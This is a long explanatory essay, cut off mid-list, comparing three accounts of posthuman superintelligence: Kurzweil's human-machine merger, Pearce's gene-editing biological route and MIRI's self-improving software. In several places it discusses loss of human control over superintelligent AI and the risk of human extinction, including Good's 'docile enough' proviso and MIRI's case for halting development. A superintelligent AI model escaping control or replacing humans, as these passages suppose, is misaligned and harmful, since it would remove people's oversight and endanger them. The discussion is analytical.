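# Three Conceptions of Posthuman Superintelligence: Kurzweil, the Biological Account and MIRI Compared

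## Transhumanism, superintelligence and the routes to it

Posthuman superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence, descended from human beings or built by them, that would far outperform the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Those who expect it disagree about what it will be. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects humans and machines to merge into a single intelligence. David Pearce, a British philosopher, expects biological descendants of humans with rewritten genes and improved organic brains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expects software that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, and it works to stop anyone from building such software.

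The idea of posthuman superintelligence developed largely among transhumanists, who believe that humans may and should use technology to exceed their present limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gives the movement's formal definition in *The Transhumanist FAQ*. Transhumanists affirm that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially by developing technologies that end ageing and enhance human capacities, and by making them widely available. The definition also includes the study of these technologies' dangers. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, the current version of the FAQ, keeps both parts.

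### Posthuman and superintelligent

Bostrom uses "posthuman" for possible future beings whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that they are no longer clearly human. The word does not imply that humans have died out. According to the FAQ, a posthuman could be a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence, an enhanced "upload" (a working computer copy of a particular person's brain), or a biological human after many small augmentations that add up to a profound change. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) later narrowed the definition to a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. These capacities are healthspan, cognition and emotion.

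The FAQ defines a superintelligence as a mind far better than the ablest humans at almost everything minds do, including scientific invention, wisdom and dealing with other people. Bostrom distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would be a weak superintelligence, because it would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a day but they would still be human thoughts. A strong superintelligence would be qualitatively better than a human mind. Speeding up a dog's brain would not give it a human intellect, and there may be ideas that human brains could not grasp at any speed, just as dogs could not grasp algebra. Bostrom doubts that the line between the two forms is sharp, since a human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything a computer can.

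The terms "posthuman" and "superintelligent" are not interchangeable. On the 2008 definition, someone who stayed vigorous for three centuries with an ordinary mind would be posthuman but not superintelligent. A program could be superintelligent with no human ancestor, no human memories and no interest in human affairs. The FAQ would still class that program as posthuman, because it applies the word both to what people might become and to what they might build. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom lists the hope of becoming posthuman and the possibility of creating superintelligent machines as separate themes. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, asks "Will Humanity's Successors Also Be Our Descendants?", and much of the disagreement between the three accounts is about the answer.

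### Good's argument and the self-improvement loop

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the five-step argument that later writers adopt or adapt.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
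4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The fourth step does not obviously follow from the third, since being a better designer than people may not mean being able to design something better than oneself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing argument in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design the first such machine. It designs better than they do, so it can produce something more intelligent than the best machine people can produce. Because people produced it, it can therefore produce something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

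Chalmers stops quoting Good's passage before the proviso about docility, but Vernor Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good (1959) had already predicted an "explosion" in a lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Yet his 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thus anticipated both Kurzweil's welcome and MIRI's alarm. He also wrongly thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

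The process Good described is usually called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. In ordinary engineering, products get better while the engineers stay about as clever as they were, but in recursive self-improvement each improvement goes into whatever will make the next one. Good pictured a machine designing its successor. Roman Yampolskiy (2015) pairs Good's passage with a statement by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who pictured a single machine that "improves both itself and its model of itself". The difference matters little to the argument, because in both cases the ability to design increases at each step.

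The loop of self-improvement need not start as soon as someone builds a learning program. According to the website *Intelligence Explosion*, a young AI left to improve itself would stall almost at once, because it would find a few small improvements and then be too weak to find more. Its programmers would have to help improve it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others, and only then would the explosion begin. So a program's small improvements to itself are evidence of an explosion only if they lead to further improvements.

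### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers set out to find what an opponent of Good's argument would have to deny. He uses "AI" for human-level artificial intelligence, "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise is qualified with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or active prevention such as a successful ban.

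The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and simple arithmetic supports him. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, an example Chalmers gives, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the start, so there is no explosion even though every generation improves on the last.

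The thesis could fail if returns diminish, if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers replies that it only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, and for enough steps to reach superintelligence. He concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, since rescaling the measure can make the same history look explosive or gradual. He therefore restates the argument for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. Better programmers may write systems that program better still, and other abilities that go along with programming will rise too. He leaves it much more open whether wisdom or happiness would also rise.

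Neither Good's loop nor Chalmers's thesis specifies what the improving mind is made of. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but this was an engineering forecast, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use. Chalmers points out that the argument does not require a classical computer, or even a computational system. He adds that enhanced human brains could also start an explosion, because an enhanced person might find methods of enhancement that no present human could. For this argument, he stipulates that intelligence depends on behaviour alone, so a machine with superintelligent outputs counts whether or not it is conscious. Pearce cannot accept this stipulation because he thinks consciousness contributes to intelligence.

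### Vinge's four routes

If the argument leaves the material open, greater-than-human intelligence might come about in more than one way. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, listed four in his 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

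Vinge called the result of any of these routes the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the future stop working. The word has since acquired other meanings, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, sorted into three schools in 2007. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Every route except biology depends directly on hardware, and Vinge noted in a later version of the essay that biology depends on it too, though less directly. Chalmers, writing in 2010, distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought software was the bottleneck. He gave somewhat better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100.

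Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely that they offered an easier route than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had also hoped that this route would be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure. Amplifying individuals could create what one of his readers called a sinister elite. Humans are also shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one developed from a human. This worry applies to the biological account as much as to the merger account, because both start with existing human beings.

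Chalmers offers a different reason for ranking the routes. He asks whether the method that first produces a human-level mind is "extendible", meaning that its users can easily improve it to produce a more intelligent mind. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but is not obviously extendible, though genetic engineering might change that. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original, although engineers could run the copy faster or alter it. Programs that learn or evolve look much easier to extend. Chalmers therefore suspects that enhancement which keeps a biological core will be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. This suspicion is a judgement about likely limits on speed and brain architecture, but it is the point that believers in the biological account most need to answer.

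### The three accounts

Each account treats one of Vinge's routes to superintelligence as the main one. None of the three favours his remaining route, in which computer networks "wake up". Some of the influence is documented. A website that collects Kurzweil's writings reprints Vinge's essay. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's intelligence explosion and cites Vinge and Kurzweil for its later name. Pearce's term "biointelligence explosion" adds a prefix to Good's phrase.

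Kurzweil starts from the human-computer interface. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* did much to popularise the word "singularity". He argues from a "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds the next. In Pearce's (2020) summary of the scenario, which *Humans and Intelligent Machines* calls "fusion", brain implants let people fuse their minds with AI, and around the middle of this century people begin to upload themselves, until the distinction between biological and nonbiological machines effectively disappears.

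Pearce expects superintelligence to come through biology. He thinks people will edit their own genes with the help of ordinary, unconscious AI and become cleverer and happier as a result. Each round of enhancement would make the next one easier. He accepts neurochips and other implants as aids, but thinks the core of the successor mind will stay organic, because he believes that digital computers are not conscious and that nobody knows how to make them so. He calls this path "co-evolution".

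MIRI is concerned about a computer becoming superintelligent, which on its account does not require the machine to feel anything. Pearce calls the outcome MIRI fears "replacement". Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It spent years on the technical problem of making superintelligent machines safe. MIRI now writes that its efforts failed to prevent "the current emergency", and that the problem is not on track to be solved in time. Vinge thought a ban would be useless, since whoever obeyed it would lose the race to someone else. MIRI (2025) has nonetheless made it a main aim to work out how governments could halt the development of superintelligence.

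Side by side, the accounts look like this:

| Account | Substrate | Route | Pace | Fate of present humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger (Kurzweil) | Brains joined to computers, later mostly computers | Implants, then uploading | Exponential, with fusion around mid-century | They become the superintelligence |
| Biological (Pearce) | Organic brains, with digital aids | Gene editing and other enhancement | Centuries or more through inherited changes; faster through self-editing, from later this century | They rewrite themselves or have posthuman descendants |
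| Machine (MIRI) | Digital computers | Self-improving software | Months to minutes once the loop takes hold | Extinction, unless the software is made safe or stopped |

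## Kurzweil's account: people merge with their machines

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the singularity as a change in people themselves. He expects them to extend their brains with layers of artificial neurons running on remote computers, until they have millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He borrows the term "singularity" from physics as a metaphor for a change too large for present minds to comprehend, and does not mean that anything will become infinite. He expects it around 2045, the same date he gave in 2005.

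Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and the merger is the fifth. Physics and chemistry came first, then life, brains and technology. After the merger, he expects intelligence to spread through the cosmos and turn ordinary matter into computers. Change speeds up from one epoch to the next. Brains grew by about a cubic inch every 100,000 years, whereas the computing power that a dollar buys now doubles about every sixteen months. Kurzweil regards the merger as a natural next step because of this scheme, but he takes his dates from a graph of computing prices.

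### The law of accelerating returns

The graph shows how many calculations per second a dollar would buy between 1939 and 2023, adjusted for inflation. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the points lie close to one. When Kurzweil wrote the 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, but the start and end figures he quoted there, 0.000007 and 135 billion calculations per second, give about 19 quadrillion. The difference is two doublings out of more than fifty, and either figure implies an average doubling time of roughly a year and a half.

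Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the latest stretch of the line. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil counted four earlier "paradigms" of computing. Engineers built computers from electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before they put many transistors on one chip. The law of accelerating returns is the claim that the trend along the whole line outlasts any one technology.

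Kurzweil explains the trend by feedback, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. Let C be the amount of computation a dollar buys. If engineers added the same amount to C each year, growth would be linear. If better computers instead speed up improvement in proportion to C, then dC/dt = kC for some constant k. The solution is C = C₀e^(kt), which doubles every (ln 2)/k years. A value of k near 0.52 gives Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months.

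The graph is better evidence that growth is exponential than that feedback causes it. Steadily rising spending on chip research could produce the same straight line with little feedback. For Kurzweil's explanation to work, feedback also has to stay proportional, the condition Chalmers identified in Good's argument about self-improving machines.

People tend to underestimate this kind of growth because they extrapolate in straight lines. Kurzweil's favourite example, according to an older profile in Fortune, is the Human Genome Project. Seven years into a fifteen-year plan, scientists had finished 1 percent of the work and critics called the goal impossible. But seven yearly doublings turn 1 percent into more than 100 percent, and the project finished on time.

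### From cheap computation to 2029 and 2045

To predict when falling computing costs will lead to human-level AI, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In *The Singularity*, an earlier piece on the website Edge, he put it at 20 million billion calculations per second, reasoning that a hundred trillion connections between neurons all work at once, each performing about 200 calculations per second. He told Science Friday that about a trillion calculations per second would match what human beings can do. The lower figure may describe human performance rather than everything that neurons do, but the two differ by a factor of 20,000, which is about nineteen years on a curve that doubles every sixteen months. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would move the date by only sixteen months, but an uncertainty this large makes 2029 less exact than it sounds.

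Hardware alone does not make a mind, and Kurzweil has never thought it would. In *So what is the singularity?*, he expected the software to come from studying the brain, which would add to the methods available for building AI. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Large language models instead gained their abilities by learning from huge quantities of text. By 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he was predicting that such a model would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. His strict version of the test lasts for hours and requires a judge who knows what computers can and cannot do.

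Kurzweil first published the 2029 date for human-level AI in 1999. By his account, experts at a Stanford conference soon afterwards mostly agreed that it would come, but expected it to take a century. Experts surveyed in 2018 still expected it in about 2060. Forecasts on the site Metaculus moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and some forecasters now name earlier years. This record counts in favour of his method, but it concerns only machine intelligence, and his forecasts about people merging with machines have not yet come due.

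Kurzweil expects AI to match every human expert by 2029 but places the singularity in 2045. In an October 2024 interview transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), his ally Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, asked why the singularity should take another sixteen years if AI keeps doubling. Kurzweil answered that more capable machines would be like having more humans, and that the singularity comes when people themselves can do what AI does. Diamandis then asked whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden intelligence explosion. Kurzweil said it would not, and that growth would be exponential and only seem like an explosion as it got faster.

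His numbers fit that answer. In the 2024 book, he expects the link to first work in the 2030s, when the machine part of a linked mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He expects the whole mind to grow many millions-fold by 2045. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at his usual rate.

### Modis's objection and Kurzweil's reply

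Kurzweil's schedule fails if exponential growth slows too soon. *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, includes a chapter by the forecaster Theodore Modis, "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", and Kurzweil's reply. Modis argues that natural growth is exponential only at first. Its rate depends on both the amount already grown, N, and the room left below a ceiling, M, so dN/dt = kN(1 − N/M). While N is much smaller than M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As N approaches M, growth slows towards zero, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

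Modis then estimates how much growth remains. If N is a quantity's current size on the S-curve and M is its ceiling, the exponential overshoots the S-curve by a fraction N/(M − N), which reaches 15 percent when N is about 13 percent of M. Beyond that point, he says, nobody could confuse the two curves, and the quantity can grow only about sevenfold more. He also estimates when a growing quantity begins to transform society, which Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve. For American oil production, transistors per chip and world population, Modis places the knee between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. That leaves room for at most a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a singularity.

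Kurzweil replied that most of Modis's examples were irrelevant. Oil and population are not information technologies, and the number of transistors on a chip is a feature of one paradigm. He said the proper measure is calculations per second per dollar, which had shown no slowdown in more than a century. He agreed that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and complained that he had already said so in his 2005 book. But he argued that a new paradigm takes over when the old one runs out, and he expected three-dimensional chips to follow flat ones. He also denied that his case rested on hardware, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

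Modis's formula alone cannot locate the ceiling while N is small, because a curve with a ceiling a hundred times higher looks just like one with a ceiling a trillion times higher. Modis therefore assumes that anything with a serious effect on society must already have completed about a tenth of its growth, which means it can grow only about tenfold more. Kurzweil's figures contradict this for computing. By those figures, price-performance doubled every sixteen months and so rose about three-hundred-fold between 2012 and 2023.

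Modis argues more persuasively that the small S-curves of successive paradigms form part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil dismissed this as irrelevant, yet he accepts that physics sets a final limit, which he placed trillions of times above the 2012 level. A trillionfold increase would take forty doublings, or about 53 years, so growth could continue to 2045 without reaching that limit. But engineers may not find each new technology on time, and four or five past successions are weak evidence that they will. In a comment printed with the chapter, Vinge asks how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires. If the curve flattens only above that level, Modis's argument does not rule out superhuman intelligence.

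### From longer lives to a mostly artificial mind

The first stage of Kurzweil's route is meant to keep people alive for the later ones. He expects AI to simulate biology so well that researchers can test huge numbers of possible drugs in days. In a March 2025 talk, also in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that people who look after their health currently gain up to four months of life expectancy from medical progress for every year they live. He expects this gain to reach a full year by around 2032, and he calls that threshold "longevity escape velocity". After that, remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking, although accidents could still kill people.

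The long-run record only weakly supports this. Kurzweil notes that human life expectancy was 40 in 1900 and is now nearly 80, a gain of just under four months a year. But much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which doesn't help someone who is already sixty. Escape velocity requires medicine to slow or reverse ageing.

In the second stage, robots enter the brain. In Worth's *Humanity Enhanced*, Kurzweil predicts nanobots the size of blood cells by 2030. He expects them to connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most human thinking, to the cloud. In his view, the neocortex is a hierarchy, with simple patterns at the bottom and abstract ideas at the top. He would attach the cloud extension to the top level, which is fairly small.

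Kurzweil expects new kinds of thought as well as faster thought. When human ancestors evolved larger foreheads, the extra neocortex made language, art and science possible. The skull prevents much further growth, but layers added in the cloud would not have that limit, so they should allow ideas that nobody can have today. Kurzweil is therefore promising what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, which is more than a human mind running at high speed.

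Current implants are far from this. Kurzweil said in 2022 that the devices made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, lacked the necessary bandwidth. In 2024 he said that paralysed patients could control a computer with a Neuralink implant, but that using a computer is still much slower than thinking.

People reach the last stage without making a separate decision. If the artificial part of a mind has a thousand times the capacity of the biological part, biology contributes only about a thousandth of the total, and that share keeps falling as the cloud grows and the brain does not. According to NPR's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?*, Kurzweil thinks people will be unable to tell whether a thought came from their biological or their computational intelligence.

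### A thousandfold or a millionfold

Kurzweil's statements differ on how large the gain will be. In the body of the 2024 book, he predicts an increase of "many millions-fold" by 2045, and he gave the same figure on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. In the March 2025 talk, he said a millionfold. But TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, an account of a January 2026 interview, quotes him as saying that everyone will be "at least a thousand times more intelligent".

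In the words TeamDay quotes, Kurzweil was talking about this smaller figure for the next ten years, to around 2036, though some summaries attach it to 2045. The earlier date agrees with the book, which places a gain of thousands in the 2030s. But he also called the smaller gain his definition of the singularity, so he was either using a lower threshold than before or bringing the event forward. TeamDay still gives his date for the singularity as 2045, and a millionfold gain remains the best-documented prediction for that year.

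Kurzweil also leaves unclear what would grow a millionfold. He sometimes speaks of computing power and sometimes of intelligence, as if they were the same quantity. Intelligence on this scale has no unit of measurement, as computing power does, and a mind with a million times the processing might solve problems only somewhat harder than before. The law of accelerating returns supports at most the claim about computing power.

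### Why the person survives

If only a millionth of a mind is biological, the original person may no longer exist. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) answers that a person is a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time. The body constantly replaces its molecules, including those in long-lived neurons, yet people don't think this makes someone a different person. The pattern continues like a ripple in a stream, which lasts while the water forming it changes.

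He builds on this with an argument about gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace a small damaged part of someone's brain with a device that does the same job. The patient is still the same person, as people with neural implants are today. Surgeons then replace another part, and another, until nothing biological remains. It doesn't seem right at any single step to say that the person has gone.

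Copying a whole brain at once is harder to accept than replacing it gradually, because the original could wake up beside the copy and would not agree to die just because the copy existed. Yet the copy might be physically identical to the result of gradual replacement. Kurzweil recognises this puzzle, and his own route is gradual replacement, which resembles the way living bodies already replace their parts.

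The argument works best for replacements that preserve the pattern, but Kurzweil wants to enlarge it a millionfold. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that even if chips could preserve consciousness, the person who remains after too many changes "may not even be you", and people might end their lives without knowing it. Kurzweil can reply that children also grow into adults with very different minds. But growing up changes a mind far less than a millionfold, and small steps that each preserve a person might still add up to a different person. His position therefore depends on continuity mattering more than similarity, which the pattern theory alone does not establish.

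Kurzweil's account also requires the artificial part of the mind to be conscious. He says no scientific test can settle this, but he would accept a machine that passed a demanding Turing test as conscious. Pearce would not, and he would see the merger as a person gradually losing consciousness.

### Why AI would not be a rival

If people become the superintelligence, they have no separate species to fear. Kurzweil writes that once the neocortex connects to the cloud, AI will be "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. He likes to say that AI did not come from Mars, meaning that people made it. In his view, people already think with the help of their phones, and a brain link would only remove the delay.

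Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and the link to arrive some years later, designed by engineers with help from superhuman AI. For part of the 2030s, then, very capable machines would exist outside human minds, and people would depend on them for the technology that is supposed to remove the danger. The fact that humans built these machines does not determine what goals they will have. Kurzweil grants that humanity's "very survival is in question" if it fails to meet the challenges of these technologies. When the moderator of his March 2025 talk asked about losing control of AI, he answered that technology has so far brought better ways of dealing with the problems it causes. His answer relies on past technologies, none of which could outthink its makers. Even a successful merger would leave open whether the enlarged minds would treat one another, or people who declined to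 merge, with kindness.

### Who else holds the merger view

Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, and Diamandis describes himself as Kurzweil's partner in promoting an exponential and positive future. Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term aim is a kind of symbiosis with AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that a merger was probably the best outcome available, because two species competing for the same things would come into conflict. Musk and Altman have presented merging largely as protection against AI, while Kurzweil sees it as what humans have always done with their tools. Randal Koene, who contributed to the volume by Eden and colleagues, argues for moving minds off biology through whole brain emulation. He has the same goal as Kurzweil but would reach it by copying the brain's functions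 into another medium.

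## The biological account: people rewrite their own genes

Kurzweil wants people to merge with machines, but Pearce gives machines a smaller role. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce describes human beings as "organic robots" whose source code is their DNA. Natural selection shaped that code to spread genes, and he expects people to rewrite it to suit themselves, using AI to help choose the edits. The brain may also become much bigger, and Pearce imagines adults growing new neurons from stem cells and reshaping the skull to hold them. Kurzweil would instead get around the skull's limited space by adding artificial neurons in the cloud.

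### Editing children and editing oneself

An edit to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo changes the germline, so every cell of the resulting child carries it and the child can pass it on. A somatic edit changes cells in a living person's body, and that person's children don't inherit it. Pearce expects people to make both kinds of edit, but at very different speeds.

On the germline route, parents start by screening embryos for the genetic variants they want, which Pearce expects to become routine. Gene therapy and genetic enhancement come next, and eventually parents have embryos with designed genomes. Parents would choose variants for their expected effects, whereas natural selection works on whatever variation arises. Pearce thinks few parents would choose a depressive child. Intelligence and mood would therefore rise together from one generation to the next. He thinks this would take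 "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", too slow to count as a biological singularity.

If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the hundredfold rise in Chalmers's illustration takes about forty-nine generations. Software might go through that many versions quickly, but human generations last about twenty-five years, so the same rise would take people about 1,200 years.

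Pearce's solution is somatic editing. Once medicine controls ageing, one person could go through many rounds of improvement without waiting for children to grow up. "Later this century", adults he calls biohackers would begin with single genes, move on to clusters and then edit hundreds at once. They would also control how strongly each gene acts in each region of the brain. A few experts would build the tools, so most biohackers would need to know no more about raw DNA than computer users know about machine code.

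A biohacker feeds data into a narrow AI, a program built for one kind of task, to simulate a proposed genetic edit, then adjusts the edit and simulates it again. A successful edit makes the person cleverer, and cleverer people write better tools for the next round. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce predicts that this process will vindicate Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent designers are proportionately better at designing intelligence. He is more cautious in *An Organic Singularity*, a set of slides, where he only asks whether the thesis holds for organic beings who edit their own genes.

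Pearce supports this account partly with an argument from MIRI. Humans and chimpanzees differ little genetically but enormously in intelligence, and MIRI concludes that a few improvements might make an AI vastly more capable. Pearce says the same should be true of people who edit their own minds. But the comparison supports editing embryos more than editing adults, because many of the genes that make human brains different from chimpanzee brains act while the brain is growing, and an adult's brain has already grown.

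The schedule is also tight. To finish forty-nine rounds by 2100, adults would have to start now and complete one about every eighteen months. Bigger gains per round would mean fewer rounds, but Pearce says that proper trials of radical enhancement in long-lived humans would take decades. He doubts that researchers could run them well, since everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique, and he expects ethics committees to reject most proposals. So he expects biohackers to go ahead without permission. He says that governments will probably try to stop them, and that there will probably be accidents and "personal tragedies".

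### A cleverer mouse and a side effect

In Pearce's example of a self-edit, a person might decide to add an extra copy of the gene GRIN2B because mice given extra copies learned better than ordinary mice. The gene codes for NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor, which is a protein on nerve cells that helps the brain strengthen connections as it learns. By Pearce's account, the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues created these "Doogie mice" in 1999, and later adjusted the gene's regulation so that it would become more active as the mice grew older.

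The mice were also more sensitive to pain. Drugs that block NR2B reduce both pain and learning, which suggests that it would be hard to change one without the other. Pearce's biohacker tries to compensate with a second edit, to SCN9A, a gene that regulates sensitivity to pain. The biohacker inserts a variant associated with a high pain threshold and makes it unusually active in the pain-sensing neurons that serve the body and face. The size of the reduction matters, because some SCN9A mutations abolish pain completely, and people who feel no pain can injure themselves without noticing.

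The second edit leaves the first one's side effect in place and turns down another part of the pain system, in the hope that the two changes will cancel out. Pearce calls solutions like this "makeshift" and compares them to taking several drugs at once, where the things to consider soon "snowball".

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of edits. Among n edits, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might interact, so two edits make one pair, twelve make 66 and three hundred make 44,850. Some effects may depend on more than two genes. Three hundred optional edits allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most might be harmless, but a biohacker would need to know which were harmful. Pearce says that people will have "heavy-duty computer software to help", so his case depends on what that software can predict.

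### Nourbakhsh's objection

Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that software could predict how rewriting their genes would change people. In a reply printed with Pearce's 2012 chapter, he argues that biohackers would have to simulate entire people and the worlds they live in to find out what happens "when Me is replaced by Me-2.0". He calls the necessary simulator the "Everything Engine". It does not exist, and he says that steady gains in computing speed will not produce it.

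A less faithful simulator would miss side effects, because no set of tests can cover every state of a complex system. Nourbakhsh's example is the Toyota Prius, whose brakes failed a handful of times because of a one-in-a-million combination of vibration, hardware and software. Engineers whose whole job was to make sure that brakes never fail had not caught it, and a human being is far more complex than a car.

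Nourbakhsh also expects side effects to accumulate. In the 1980s, roboticists tried to build intelligence in layers, perfecting simple behaviours before adding more complex ones. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth there were more side effects than the engineers could handle. Nourbakhsh suspects that biohackers would likewise end up spending all their time on the unintended consequences of earlier edits. If he is right, the gains from each round would shrink, and by Chalmers's arithmetic there would then be no intelligence explosion.

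Nourbakhsh also worries that biohackers would depend on the companies that sell the editing tools. He imagines such a company offering a discount to customers whose edited genomes make them order a particular brand of root beer at parties.

Pearce thinks the AI story needs the same simulator, because a superintelligent machine would have to reason fully about the consequences of every possible action. This claim looks weaker now than when he wrote it. The best recent example of progress in AI was then Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, and AI has since advanced enormously without an Everything Engine. Programmers can run a new version of a program, measure what it does and delete it if it fails. Pearce himself lists among software's advantages that people can copy it without limit and easily edit, test and debug it. Nobody can treat a person that way, so the missing simulator is a much bigger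 problem for Pearce than for MIRI.

### Copying variants that people already carry

Pearce's best answer is that biohackers don't need to simulate a whole person to test an edit if someone already carries the variant naturally. In *January*, a collection of his online posts, Pearce (2026) points to people whose mood is naturally very high, including Jo Cameron, who cannot feel pain or anxiety. He hopes researchers will sequence the genomes of such people's close relatives, and he wants prospective parents to be able to choose similar genomes for their children. Someone who copies a variant from a healthy adult at least knows that one person has lived with it for decades.

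He thinks that modifying about a dozen genes, including SCN9A, could make unpleasant experience trivial. To find good combinations, he hopes for an equivalent of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and predicts shapes without simulating every step of folding. A similar program for genomes might predict the effects of an edit without modelling a whole person.

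Pearce also questions the standard of safety that critics apply. He points out that every act of sexual reproduction is already "an unpoliced genetic experiment", and nobody tests the result beforehand. This is a fair point about embryos, whose genes will be a gamble whether or not anyone edits them. It is weaker for healthy adults, because editing could damage a brain that already works.

Copying also works only within the range of people who already exist. A program like AlphaFold needs examples to learn from, and there are no superintelligent people whose genomes it could study. Pearce wants to go beyond that range. He argues that intelligent designers could "leap across" gaps that natural selection cannot cross, because every intermediate step has to survive and reproduce. But nobody has tested these new designs by living with them, so biohackers would need something like Nourbakhsh's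 simulator after all. Pearce admits that what lies across the gaps is mostly unknown.

In his 2026 posts he also concedes "huge challenges" even for the dozen mood genes. Many genes influence each trait, each gene influences many traits, and the effects depend on a person's development and environment. His answer to Nourbakhsh makes modest enhancement believable, but an explosion would still need predictive tools that nobody has built.

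### The six criteria of full-spectrum superintelligence

Pearce thinks this editing should produce more than high intelligence as IQ tests measure it. *The Biointelligence Explosion* gives six criteria for a full-spectrum superintelligence, a list Pearce calls provisional and incomplete.

1. It can bind separate features, such as colour, shape and movement, into whole objects, and run a model of its surroundings almost in real time. Some people with brain damage lose part of this ability and can see only one object at a time, or cannot see motion.
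2. It has a self, or something equivalent, that is unified at least for a moment. Without one, Pearce says, there is no entity to call intelligent, only a collection of algorithms.
3. It can take other perspectives and follow thoughts about thoughts, as when one person believes that another hopes that a third is afraid. Pearce attributes much of the human species' success to this skill, because it makes complex cooperation possible.
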